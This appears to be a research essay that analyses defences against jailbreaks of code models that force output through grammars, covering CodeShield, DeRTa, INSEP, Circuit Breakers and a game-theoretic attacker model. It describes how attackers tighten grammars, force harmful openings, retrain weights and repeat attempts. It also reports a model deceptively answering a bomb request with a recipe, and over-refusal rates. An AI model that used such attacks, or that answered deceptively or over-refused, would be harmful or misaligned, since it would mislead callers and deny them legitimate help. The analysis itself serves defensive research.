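If a grammar rules out refusals, a model needs a harmless fallback to stay safe, meaning a harmless answer that the grammar still allows. GPT-5's empty statement is one such answer, but a caller can easily forbid it. Zhang, Lu and Li therefore require that a fallback do nothing the malicious request asks for and that it be hard for a caller to exclude.

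A refusal written as a code comment meets the first requirement but not the second. An attacker loses nothing by forbidding comments, because malicious programs work just as well without them.

Zhang, Lu and Li built a defence called CodeShield on these requirements. It trains a model to answer malicious requests with honeypot code, which is valid, varied and unrelated to the request. The term "honeypot" comes from computer security, where it means a decoy system set up to attract intruders.

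### Ranking refusals, honeypot code and harmful code

For every malicious request, CodeShield trains the model to prefer a refusal in ordinary language to honeypot code, and honeypot code to harmful code. The model should therefore refuse when it can write freely, and write honeypot code when a grammar rules out the refusal.

The same ranking has to work in both situations because the model may be unable to distinguish them. The decoder applies the mask after the model has computed its scores, so a caller can attach a grammar without mentioning it in the prompt.

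To build the training data, the researchers started with PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety examples. A language model picked out 744 requests for malicious code. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expanded these to 2,000 and wrote a refusal for each. The researchers got the harmful examples by querying the model under training with a code grammar attached, as an attacker would.

The researchers took the honeypot code from OpenCodeInstruct, a large collection of ordinary programming examples, drawing five pieces at random for each request. Because the selection doesn't depend on the request, the code almost never does what the user asked for. Drawing the five pieces separately also gives five different structures.

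Each piece of honeypot code then appears in two preference pairs, as the worse answer when paired with a refusal and as the better answer when paired with a harmful program. This gives ten pairs per request and 20,000 in total. No pair compares a refusal with harmful code, so the model has to learn to prefer the refusal from how each compares with the honeypot code.

### How the preference pairs change the model

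CodeShield learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a standard training method. Some older methods first train a separate model to score answers. DPO skips that step and adjusts the language model directly, using a frozen copy of the original for reference. It gives an answer *y* to a prompt *p* the score

$$s(p, y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

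where *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy and β is a positive constant. The score is above zero if training has made the answer more likely and below zero if it has made the answer less likely. For a better answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a worse answer *y*<sup>−</sup>, training tries to minimise the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(p, y^+) - s(p, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

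Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the honeypot code 22,000 times as likely as before, relative to the harmful program. The difference in scores is then 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a factor this large because they compound over a whole program. For example, raising each of 200 token probabilities by 5% multiplies the program's probability by about 17,000.

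The loss depends only on how the *ratio* between the two answers changes, and this explains what the second kind of pair adds. Take the earlier example of a model that gives 90% of its probability to refusals, 8% to harmless code and 2% to harmful code. Suppose that training on refusals raises their share to 99% and shrinks both kinds of code in proportion, to 0.8% and 0.2%. Without a constraint, harmful answers are now ten times rarer. But if we remove the refusals and rescale the rest, the harmful share is

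$$\frac{0.2}{0.8 + 0.2} = 20\%$$

which is exactly where it started. If training also changes the ratio of harmless to harmful code from 4:1 to 99:1, the share falls to 1%. CodeShield's pairs of honeypot and harmful code act on this second ratio, which ordinary safety training may leave alone.

This training could also make the model worse at programming, or teach it to answer everything with random code. The researchers therefore added 40,000 ordinary programming tasks and trained the model to reproduce good solutions to them.

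### Results under a Python grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li tested CodeShield on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using the same two collections of malicious requests they used to test their attack. They compared it with the original models and with a version trained only to prefer refusals over harmful code. The table gives averages over the two collections, in per cent.

| Model | Training | Attack success: no constraint | Attack success: Python grammar | Malicious rate: no constraint | Malicious rate: Python grammar |
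|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original | 28.4 | 83.1 | 22.1 | 54.1 |
| | Refusals only | 5.4 | 77.4 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| | CodeShield | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 71.9 | 84.3 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| | Refusals only | 34.3 | 45.5 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| | CodeShield | 22.6 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Original | 54.5 | 66.7 | 35.2 | 32.9 |
| | Refusals only | 9.5 | 46.6 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
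| | CodeShield | 4.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The gap between results in an ordinary test and results under the grammar was clearest for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training on refusals alone made the model look very safe in the ordinary test, reducing attack success from 28.4% to 5.4%, but barely reduced attack success under the grammar. CodeShield reduced attack success under the grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%.

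On the other two models, refusal training partly carried over, cutting attack success under the grammar by 39 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 20 points on LLaMA3-8B. So, unlike in the imaginary example, refusal training can shift the balance between harmless and harmful code, but it does so unreliably. With CodeShield, all three models were safer under the grammar than the original models were without one.

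The judge's disagreements with the researchers could hide the difference between 2% and 6%, so they matter more for these low rates than for the high ones.

The researchers also varied the number of honeypot samples per request from one to ten on the two Qwen models. Attack success tended to fall with more samples, while programming skill barely changed. They attribute the drop to the extra comparisons between harmful and harmless code. But using ten samples instead of one both increases the variety of the code and gives the model ten times as many pairs to learn from, and this test cannot separate the two effects. Repeating a single sample ten times would be a useful control.

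This test also did not need variety for its main purpose, because the grammar was fixed and no one was trying to exclude the honeypot code. In a separate test, an attacker did try to exclude it by tightening the grammar for up to ten rounds, and gained little.

### Why one model was safer with the constraint

After CodeShield training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful output for 22.6% of requests when it could write freely, and for only 5.6% under the grammar. This result in the table looks backwards, and Zhang, Lu and Li do not explain it.

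The harmful training examples may be responsible. The researchers collected all of them under a grammar, so every one is bare Python from the first token. A model that writes freely often begins with a sentence of agreement, then gives the program and an explanation, but the training pairs never included an answer in that form as the worse choice. Refusal-only training used the same kind of harmful example and left an even higher rate of 34.3%, which fits this explanation. That result also counts against the idea that CodeShield suffers from having no direct comparison between refusals and harmful code, because refusal-only training had that comparison and did worse.

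But the other two models were trained on the same kind of example, and their rates without a constraint fell to 2.1% and 4.8%, so something about Qwen2.5-7B must matter too. It was the most compliant of the three to begin with, giving harmful output for 71.9% of requests without any attack, so perhaps its tendency to comply in ordinary language was harder to remove. Adding harmful examples collected without a grammar to the training data would test this.

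An attacker does not have to use a grammar, and asking this version of Qwen2.5-7B directly works better than using one. A fair measure of CodeShield's protection is therefore the higher of the rates with and without a grammar, which is 22.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 7.9% for LLaMA3-8B. All three are still large improvements on the original models.

### The cost in programming skill

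The researchers measured the side effects with two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Original | Refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 44.9 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 53.7 | 45.2 | 46.9 |

Zhang, Lu and Li call the drop in performance acceptable. That is fair for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but few developers would readily accept the drop for LLaMA3-8B. It lost nearly seven points, or about one in eight of the problems it could previously solve. Even with three attempts per problem, its score fell from 67.3% to 62.9%.

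The damage probably comes from the further training itself rather than the honeypot code, because all three models scored lower after refusal-only training than after CodeShield. A larger developer might avoid the damage by adding these pairs to its normal safety training.

Qwen2.5-7B's average improved only because its MBPP score rose from 37.4% to 44.9%; its HumanEval score fell by three points. The researchers attribute gains like this to the 40,000 ordinary tasks. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much the safety training itself reduced performance, since the extra practice may have offset some of the loss.

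### Refusing late or after a forced opening

Two other training methods address the weakness that Qi and colleagues described, in which safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found the same pattern when they sent 800 attack prompts to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. It refused 480 times, and in all but two cases the refusal began within the first five tokens. Their method, DeRTa, trains a model to refuse at any point in an answer. For a request *q*, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*, it minimises

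$$L = -\log P(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, h_{<t})$$

The first term places a random-length piece of the harmful answer before the refusal and trains the model to continue with the refusal. This resembles the training that Qi and colleagues tried. The second term trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position in the harmful answer, so an answer of 300 tokens provides 300 examples of stopping. The loss leaves out the harmful tokens themselves, so the model does not learn to produce them.

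On LLaMA3-70B, DeRTa reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%, and the model's average score on helpfulness tests fell by only half a point. One of the six, CodeAttack, hides the request in an unfinished program and tells the model to answer only in Python. Its success rate fell from 86% to 21.5%, and from 80.5% to 5.5% on Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model.

The instruction to write only Python is a soft constraint, so a model trained with DeRTa can still refuse in words. A Python grammar might allow only the first word of the refusal, because "sorry", like "I", is a legal variable name. DeRTa's training does not cover what the model should write after that word.

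In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mainly defend against people who edit a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. Part of their training deals with forced openings. They collected 86 agreeable ways to begin an answer, including numbered steps, headings and the start of a code block. Each time a harmful request comes up in training, the program picks one at random and trains the model to refuse after it.

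The researchers then tested the models with openings that had not appeared in training, and a classifier scored the harm in each answer from zero to one. Across eight models, the average score under this attack fell from 0.339 to 0.036. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.022. When they left the forced openings out of training, that model scored 0.062, so the other parts of INSEP account for roughly half of the improvement.

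This training should help when a schema forces a harmful opening and then allows free text, as in the CCS paper's EnumAttack, because the model can still refuse in the free text. Against a grammar that allows only code, it has the same limit as the training that Qi and colleagues tried.

CodeShield may have the opposite gap. Its honeypot examples are whole programs that are harmless from the first token, so they don't show the model how to turn away from a harmful program it has already begun. If the preference for honeypot code is as shallow as the preference for refusals often is, a grammar that forces the first lines could get past it. One remedy, borrowed from DeRTa, is to train on programs that begin harmfully and continue harmlessly.

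### Circuit Breakers under constraints

Circuit Breakers train a model so that it cannot coherently continue a harmful answer. As the model writes, each layer of its network produces internal states, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The training changes these states when they represent harmful content. In principle this suits constrained output well, because it does not depend on particular words being available.

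In the CCS paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 50 harmful requests to compare the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published version trained with Circuit Breakers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (changes only the prompt) | 82 | 6 |
| EnumAttack (forces text through the schema) | 84 | 32 |
| DictAttack (splits the request between prompt and schema) | 24 | 14 |
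| AutoDAN-Turbo and EnumAttack combined | 94 | 78 |

The defence cut the prompt attack's success rate to nearly zero and EnumAttack's from 84% to 32%. DictAttack is a weak test here, because this small model could rarely follow the attack's instructions even without the defence. The combined attack succeeded 78% of the time. With only 50 requests, each figure could be off by ten points or more, but that does not explain the gap between 32% and 78%.

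Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt attack frames the request so that the harmful internal state never forms, which leaves the defence nothing to disrupt. The schema then commits the model to a harmful answer step by step. They also point out that a disrupted model might otherwise stop, but the decoder masks the end token until the text satisfies the grammar. The model therefore has to keep writing, and the defence can only lower the quality of the text.

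The defence did not noticeably harm normal use of schemas. The share of valid outputs changed by at most two percentage points on three of the four difficulty levels. On the hardest level it rose from 48% to 54%, a difference of three schemas out of 50.

EnumAttack works by forcing text, so these results do not show how Circuit Breakers would handle an ordinary Python grammar. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from tests of Circuit Breakers without output constraints. On Llama-3.1-8B, Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of persuasive prompts from 65.5% to 3.5%, but that of CodeAttack only from 35% to 27.7%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 41.7% to 39.2%.

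Chua and colleagues also found that requests disguised as code looked much like harmless requests in the models' internal states, and that the signs of harm that appeared while the model was answering were weaker than for other attacks. Circuit Breakers relies on those signs, so it may be less effective against such requests. CodeSpear, however, states its malicious request in plain language, so the model should have a much better chance of recognising it. I expect Circuit Breakers to do better against CodeSpear than against CodeAttack, but this needs to be tested.

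### Retraining a downloaded model

All of these methods store their protection in the model's weights, and anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

Brugere and colleagues found that training a small Llama model on harmful examples for 100 steps made INSEP, Circuit Breakers and five other defences almost useless. After this training, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727, and the seven defended ones scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Chua and colleagues report that about 160 harmful examples were enough to break their own method. Neither team tested CodeShield, but nothing in its design suggests it would withstand much more training.

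This kind of training still means an attacker has to do more than attach a grammar. It is most useful on a hosted service, where callers cannot change the weights.

### Is it honest to return unrelated code?

A model trained with CodeShield might mistake legitimate security work for an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft of the company's rules for model behaviour, mentions a security company that wants phishing emails to train the software that protects its customers. If such a company asked for a program that generates these emails, and attached a Python grammar so that its system could run the answer directly, the model might return a program that sorts a list instead.

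With a refusal in words, the company would at least know what had happened. But the sorting program passes the syntax check and may run without an error. Anyone who read it would see at once that something was wrong, but in an automated system perhaps no one reads it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Sandbagging here means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for not helping, but it should be open about not doing so.

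Honeypot code does not fit the definition of sandbagging well, since a caller would hardly mistake a sorting program for a sincere attempt at a phishing generator. But it clearly fails the constitution's requirement of openness. The constitution does not apply to the models Zhang, Lu and Li tested, and Anthropic notes that even some of its own specialised models do not fully fit it. It is still a good statement of what a caller can reasonably expect.

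OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model should follow the instruction with the higher authority when two conflict, and that hard safety boundaries outrank a user's request. On that principle, a caller cannot obtain a dangerous program by insisting on a format. The principle does not determine whether the model should decline openly or quietly.

The argument for silently giving a harmless answer depends on the model being unable to refuse. If a grammar excludes every form of refusal, the model can write only harmful or harmless code, and harmless code is plainly better. The argument doesn't apply when the model could have refused, as in an example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The paper describes taking a Llama model whose refusals had been removed and training it against probes, which are small classifiers that detect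 signs of harm in a model's internal states. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. No grammar constrained its output, and the original Llama model had declined the request.

CodeShield ranks refusals above honeypot code to prevent this. But both count as safe in the attack success rate, so the published rates don't show how often the trained models returned unrelated code when they were free to refuse.

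A fourth rank would remove much of the objection. The model could learn to prefer harmless code with a comment saying that the code does not carry out the request, and to leave out the comment only when the grammar forbids one. Honest callers have little reason to forbid comments, so most would get the comment. An attacker who forbids comments would get ordinary honeypot code, as now. The comment would make it slightly easier for an attacker's software to recognise a failed attempt, but a program that sorts a list already reveals the failure.

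How much this matters depends on how often honest requests trigger the honeypot code, which Zhang, Lu and Li did not measure. HumanEval and MBPP test ordinary programming, not legitimate security work. The closest evidence comes from Chua and colleagues, who trained models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of CodeShield's first 744 requests. Wrongful refusals on a test of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose from 10.9% to 48.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.1% to 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. With Circuit Breakers, the rates were 11.3% for Llama and 5.7% for Qwen. CodeShield uses different pairs and adds 40,000 ordinary tasks, so its rate could be much lower than in these DPO runs.

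Even a low rate of false alarms could affect many people. If one request in 1,000 is malicious and the model mistakes 1% of honest requests for malicious ones, then 100,000 requests produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. More than nine in ten of the callers who receive honeypot code would be honest. Developers could measure the real rate by sending a model legitimate security tasks under an ordinary grammar and counting how often it returns unrelated code.

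## The contest as a game

In a simple game, harmless code is hard for an attacker to exclude when it shares its structure with the harmful code the attacker wants. CodeShield trains a model to write varied harmless code, on the theory that variety makes the code hard to exclude, but in the game a varied fallback without this overlap can fail completely. This suggests that a defence should aim for overlap rather than variety. The game is only an illustration, because its numbers are invented and real decoders do not quite follow its rules.

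### The rules

The defender moves first, by training a language model. For any malicious request, the trained model gives some probability to every possible answer. The attacker studies those probabilities and then chooses an output constraint with the allowed set *C*. The decoder draws one answer from *C*, and the attacker wins if that answer is harmful. If *h*(*C*) is the total probability of the harmful answers in *C*, and *s*(*C*) that of the harmless ones, the attacker's chance of success is

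$$\text{success}(C) = \frac{h(C)}{h(C) + s(C)}$$

This formula conditions on the allowed set, as in the earlier example where excluding refusals raised the harmful share from 2% to 20%. A real decoder masks one token at a time, which gives the same result if the constraint restricts only the first token. In other cases the formula is an idealisation.

An attacker in this game who has downloaded the weights can compute the probability of any answer. On a hosted service, the attacker can estimate the probabilities by sending the same request many times, and a type of answer that makes up 10% of the output will almost certainly appear within 50 tries. Security researchers usually assume the attacker has such knowledge anyway, and there is evidence that they should. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each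 one, most of them more than 90% of the time.

However, the attacker has to choose from a limited collection of available constraints, and the results below depend heavily on what that collection contains. If a constraint could allow exactly the harmful programs, the attacker would always win. Grammars can't do this because they describe syntax, and harm depends on what a program does and to whom. For example, a grammar can forbid loops, but it can't single out loops that delete someone else's files.

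### Ten code structures

Suppose an ordinary code grammar has already excluded refusals, and each remaining program has one of ten structures, such as a single statement or a loop inside a function. The attacker can allow or forbid each structure but cannot choose between programs with the same structure.

Harmful programs have 2% of the probability, spread evenly over five of the structures, so each of the five contains 0.4%. Harmless programs have the other 98%, and the defender decides only which structures to put them in.

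| Where the harmless 98% sits | Success with the ordinary grammar | Attacker's best move | Success after that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one structure without harmful code | 2% | Forbid that structure | 100% |
| Evenly over the five structures without harmful code | 2% | Forbid all five | 100% |
| Evenly over all ten structures | 2% | Forbid the five without harmful code | 3.9% |
| Evenly over the five structures with harmful code | 2% | None helps | 2% |

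The first row resembles GPT-5's tendency to answer with an empty statement, which an attacker could forbid by adding one rule to the grammar. The second row has five times as many harmless structures but protects no better, because the attacker can forbid all of them without losing any harmful code.

When the harmless code covers all ten structures, each contains 9.8%. The attacker forbids the five without harmful code, which leaves 49% harmless and 2% harmful:

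$$\frac{2}{49 + 2} \approx 3.9\%$$

This is a good defence, but half of the harmless code contributes nothing to it. In the last row, the defender moves that half to where the harmful code is. Each of the five structures then has 19.6% harmless code and 0.4% harmful code, a ratio of 49 to 1 whichever of them the attacker allows.

Real harmful programs would not divide so evenly. Suppose harmful code has a probability of 1.6% in one structure and 0.1% in each of the other four. If the defender still spreads the harmless code evenly over the five, the attacker allows only the first structure and succeeds 7.5% of the time (1.6/21.2). To get back to 2%, the defender has to match the proportions of the harmful code, giving harmless code a probability of 78.4% in the first structure and 4.9% in each of the others. The best defence here is therefore less varied than the even spread, with four fifths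 of the harmless code in a single structure.

### A limit on the attacker's success

These results follow from one rule. Suppose that, for every constraint available to the attacker, the allowed set contains at least *k* times as much harmless probability as harmful probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the success formula by *h*(*C*) gives

$$\text{success}(C) = \frac{1}{1 + s(C)/h(C)} \le \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

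The highest possible *k* is zero in the first two rows of the table, 24.5 in the third and 49 in the last, and the rule gives the success rates shown.

In this example the defender can find *k* by checking the structures one at a time. If every structure has at least *k* times as much harmless code as harmful code, then so does any combination of them, because both amounts add up. An attacker therefore only needs to allow the structure with the lowest ratio of harmless to harmful code.

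Placing harmless code well can ensure that the attacker gains nothing by tightening the grammar, but it cannot push the attacker's success rate below 2%, because the attacker can always leave the ordinary grammar as it is. Getting below 2% takes training that makes harmful code less likely overall.

For a real model, nobody can check every available constraint, because there are infinitely many grammars and some basic questions about them, such as whether two context-free grammars share any string, are undecidable. A developer can measure the ratio only for constraints that someone has thought to try, so the true *k* may be lower than the lowest ratio found so far, but not higher.

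Under this rule, CodeShield also has a weakness in how it chooses its honeypot code. Zhang, Lu and Li draw the examples at random from ordinary programming exercises, so their model learns harmless code that resembles those exercises. How much this code overlaps with the harmful code for a particular request is partly luck. For example, a program that spreads across a network probably uses libraries that rarely appear in exercises.

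A developer could instead pick harmless examples that use the same libraries and structures as the harmful answer. But the closer the match, the harder it is to keep the code harmless. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or most of a piece of ransomware, depending on who has the key. Random selection avoids this problem, but someone would have to check closely matched examples.

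### The rule under token-by-token masking

Masking can weaken the limit. Conditioning raises the probability of every allowed text by the same factor, but masking can raise some far more than others. Let *r* be the smallest factor for any harmless text divided by the largest factor for any harmful one. The limit becomes

$$\text{success}(C) \le \frac{1}{1 + rk}$$

In the five-bit example from Özgü and colleagues, 17 strings are allowed. If only 00000 is harmful, *k* is 16. Masking multiplies the probability of 00000 by 16 and leaves the others unchanged, so *r* is 1/16. The limit therefore rises from 1/17 to 1/2, and the decoder produces 00000 exactly half the time.

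With the same *r*, a *k* of 49 would guarantee only that success stays below about 25%, compared with 2% under conditioning. The 25% figure is for the worst case, and success would be lower than under conditioning if masking favoured the harmless programs.

A decoder that conditioned exactly would keep *r* at one. The add-on that Özgü and colleagues built comes closer to exact conditioning than plain masking does, but it has to learn from 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar. That suits a developer who uses one grammar for months, but an attacker who tightens the constraint sends a new grammar every time, and the provider would have to retrain the add-on each time.

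### Why moving second helps

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing their own. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the leader must be unable to back out. A developer who has released a model's weights is such a leader, at least until the next version.

Moving first can be an advantage. In Conitzer's example, the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

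| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out, so they pick Left, and both get 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player prefers Right, and the row player gets 2. The row player does even better by committing to a lottery. If they commit to playing Down with a probability of 51% and Up with 49%, the column player still prefers Right, and the row player gets 2.49 on average.

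The leader gains because the two players' interests partly coincide. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, committing first does not help and can hurt. Columbia University's *Lecture note 16 Stackelberg games* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who must commit to a single action first will lose. A player who commits to playing each action with a probability of one third loses nothing on average, even if the opponent knows the odds.

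John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. His minimax theorem says

$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{a_2} u(\sigma_1, a_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{a_1} u(a_1, \sigma_2)$$

where *u* is the first player's payoff, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are single actions, and σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are lotteries over them. On the left is the most the first player can guarantee after announcing a lottery to an opponent who responds as harmfully as possible. On the right, the opponent has to announce a lottery first. The two amounts are equal, so a player with the right lottery has nothing to fear from announcing it.

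The follower may know the lottery but must not see the result of the draw before moving. Conitzer points out that a leader who draws first and then commits to the result gains nothing from randomising. Language models meet this condition because the decoder draws the answer only after the attacker has fixed the constraint.

In the game with ten code structures, suppose the defender must put all the harmless code into a single structure. If the attacker had to choose the constraint first, the defender could pick a structure that the constraint allows, and the attacker would succeed at most 2% of the time. But the attacker chooses second, so it can exclude the defender's structure and succeed 100% of the time. If the defender can instead spread the harmless code in proportion to the harmful code, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time in either order, so choosing second gives no advantage. Von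 Neumann's theorem doesn't directly cover this game because success is a ratio rather than an ordinary average payoff, but the game is simple enough to solve by hand.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that real security problems are seldom purely zero-sum. A provider also wants to serve honest callers, and the attacker doesn't care whether they are served. A lottery that is ideal against attackers may therefore be a bad choice if it gives unrelated code to too many honest callers.

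### Randomised image classifiers

Researchers in image recognition had already studied a similar contest, in which an attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice but enough that a classifier mislabels it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, modelled this as a zero-sum game with a small penalty on the attacker for making changes. They proved that no pair of strategies is stable if neither side can randomise, because the best attack on any classifier makes some other classifier a better choice for the defender. An attack tailored to a known classifier also does strictly better than one that must work against any classifier, so moving second helps here too.

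They also proved that for any single classifier, some random mix of two classifiers does better in the worst case. Their intuition is that an attack on one classifier should fail on the other, so each attack works only part of the time. Under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, a classifier trained in the usual way to resist attacks was right 42% of the time, and their mix was right 55% of the time. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, then let the attacker randomise as well and proved that the game has no duality gap, so the order of moves no longer matters.

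The mix lost its advantage under a better attack. Pinot and colleagues had tested it by changing each image in the direction that most increased the average error of the two classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this direction can lead to an image that fools neither classifier, even when fooling one of them would be easy. Their attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. In their version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the mix had an accuracy of 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under the new one, which is lower than the 45.7% the first classifier scored alone. When they varied the odds between the two classifiers, the best choice under the new attack was to use only the first.

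Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three classifiers that other researchers had trained to differ from one another. Each was about 87% accurate on images altered to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images altered to fool itself. If every attack could fool only one of the three, a random choice among them would be right about 58% of the time. Under the new attack, the random choice was right 14.9% of the time, so a single small change often fooled more than one classifier. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later gave the exact conditions under which such a mix is useful.

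A developer could make the same mistake with honeypot code by counting the different programs a model writes and assuming that an attacker has to exclude them one by one. If all the programs share a feature that harmful code lacks, or all lack a feature that harmful code needs, the attacker can exclude them with a single rule. The developer could detect this problem by measuring the lowest ratio of harmless to harmful code under any constraint, instead of counting programs.

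### When the attacker supplies the answer

So far the attacker could not single out harmful programs, but a real grammar can do so trivially by containing the complete text of one and allowing nothing else. The formula then gives a success rate of 100%, whatever the defender has done, even though the attacker already had the program and has learned nothing from the model.

A fair measure of success should therefore take account of how much of the answer the constraint left to the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, whose work on rebuilding grammars during generation has nothing to do with attacks, use a quantity that fits this purpose:

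$$\text{free bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |M_t|$$

Here |*M<sub>t</sub>*| is the number of tokens that the mask allows at step *t*. A token that the grammar forces adds zero bits, because log<sub>2</sub> 1 is zero. In one test, a position that accepted any variable name allowed 32,451 tokens at its first step, which adds about 15 bits.

Free bits also determine the probability that a process choosing evenly among the allowed tokens at every step would produce the same text, which is one in 2<sup>free bits</sup>. With 20 free bits, that is about one in a million. With zero free bits, the text is certain because only one token is allowed at each step, so the attacker could have produced it without the model.

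The number of free bits exaggerates what the model contributed, since many other texts would have served the attacker just as well, such as the same program with a variable renamed. Even so, the extremes are far apart. If a Python grammar allows around 1,000 tokens at a typical step, a 300-token program has about 3,000 free bits, while a program copied from the grammar has none.

An attacker usually needs to supply very little information to tighten a grammar. Choosing one of ten structures to forbid takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, and in the first row of the table, doing so raised the success rate from 2% to 100%. The objection that the attacker supplied the answer therefore applies to a grammar that spells out a program, but not to one that only rules out a fallback. For grammars in between, such as one that forces half of a program, researchers could report the free bits along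 with the success rate.

### When tightening removes the wrong code

In the third row of the table, the attacker could forbid five structures without losing any harmful code. This assumption is generous to the attacker, because a feature that appears in harmless programs often appears in harmful ones too.

Suppose the model's output is spread over the same ten structures just as evenly, but the attacker can forbid only one feature. That feature appears in four of the structures without harmful code and three of those with it, so forbidding it leaves three structures. Together they hold 29.4% of the original probability as harmless code and 0.8% as harmful code, so the attacker succeeds 2.6% of the time. This is barely better than the 2% success rate with no constraint, and the attacker has given up three of the five ways to write the harmful program.

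The loss is worse if the program the attacker needs was in one of those three. The remaining programs may be harmful in some general sense but useless to the attacker. When Zhang, Lu and Li tested ten rounds of tightening against CodeShield, the malicious rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one collection of requests fell from 4.4% to 0.16%. They attribute the attacker's small gains to the rules against honeypot code, which also exclude much of what a malicious program needs.

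To capture this in the game, *h*(*C*) should count only programs that do what the attacker asked. Success then corresponds to the malicious rate instead of the broader attack success rate.

### Trying again and again

An attacker who fails can send the request again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

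An attack that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and one that succeeds in 2% has a 64% chance. Even the best arrangement of harmless code in the table therefore gives only modest protection against a patient attacker. Keeping the chance below 5% over 50 attempts would require a success rate of no more than about 1 in 1,000 per attempt, which means a *k* of about 975.

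Published rates are averages over many requests, however, and very different models can have the same 2% average. If every request works 2% of the time, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed for about 64% of requests. If one request in ten works 20% of the time and the rest never work, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed for only about 10% of requests.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to several models, up to 10,000 times each, with random changes such as scrambled letters and odd capitalisation. Asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests, or one of the 159. If every request had that chance of success on each attempt, about 95% would have succeeded at least once in 500 attempts. When the requests were repeated 500 times without changes, about 19% did, so the risk must have been concentrated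 in some of the requests. The 95% estimate is rough because it rests on a single success, but it is far above 19%.

Random changes to the wording helped far more than plain repetition. They raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure after 500 attempts to 68%, and after 10,000 attempts to 78%. GPT-4o reached 89%. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so luck still played a large part. Across the models, the success rate approximately followed the curve

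$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the result after 10,000 text attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average. These models are now old, and today's rates may be very different. But a test with one attempt per request could mislead just as badly today.

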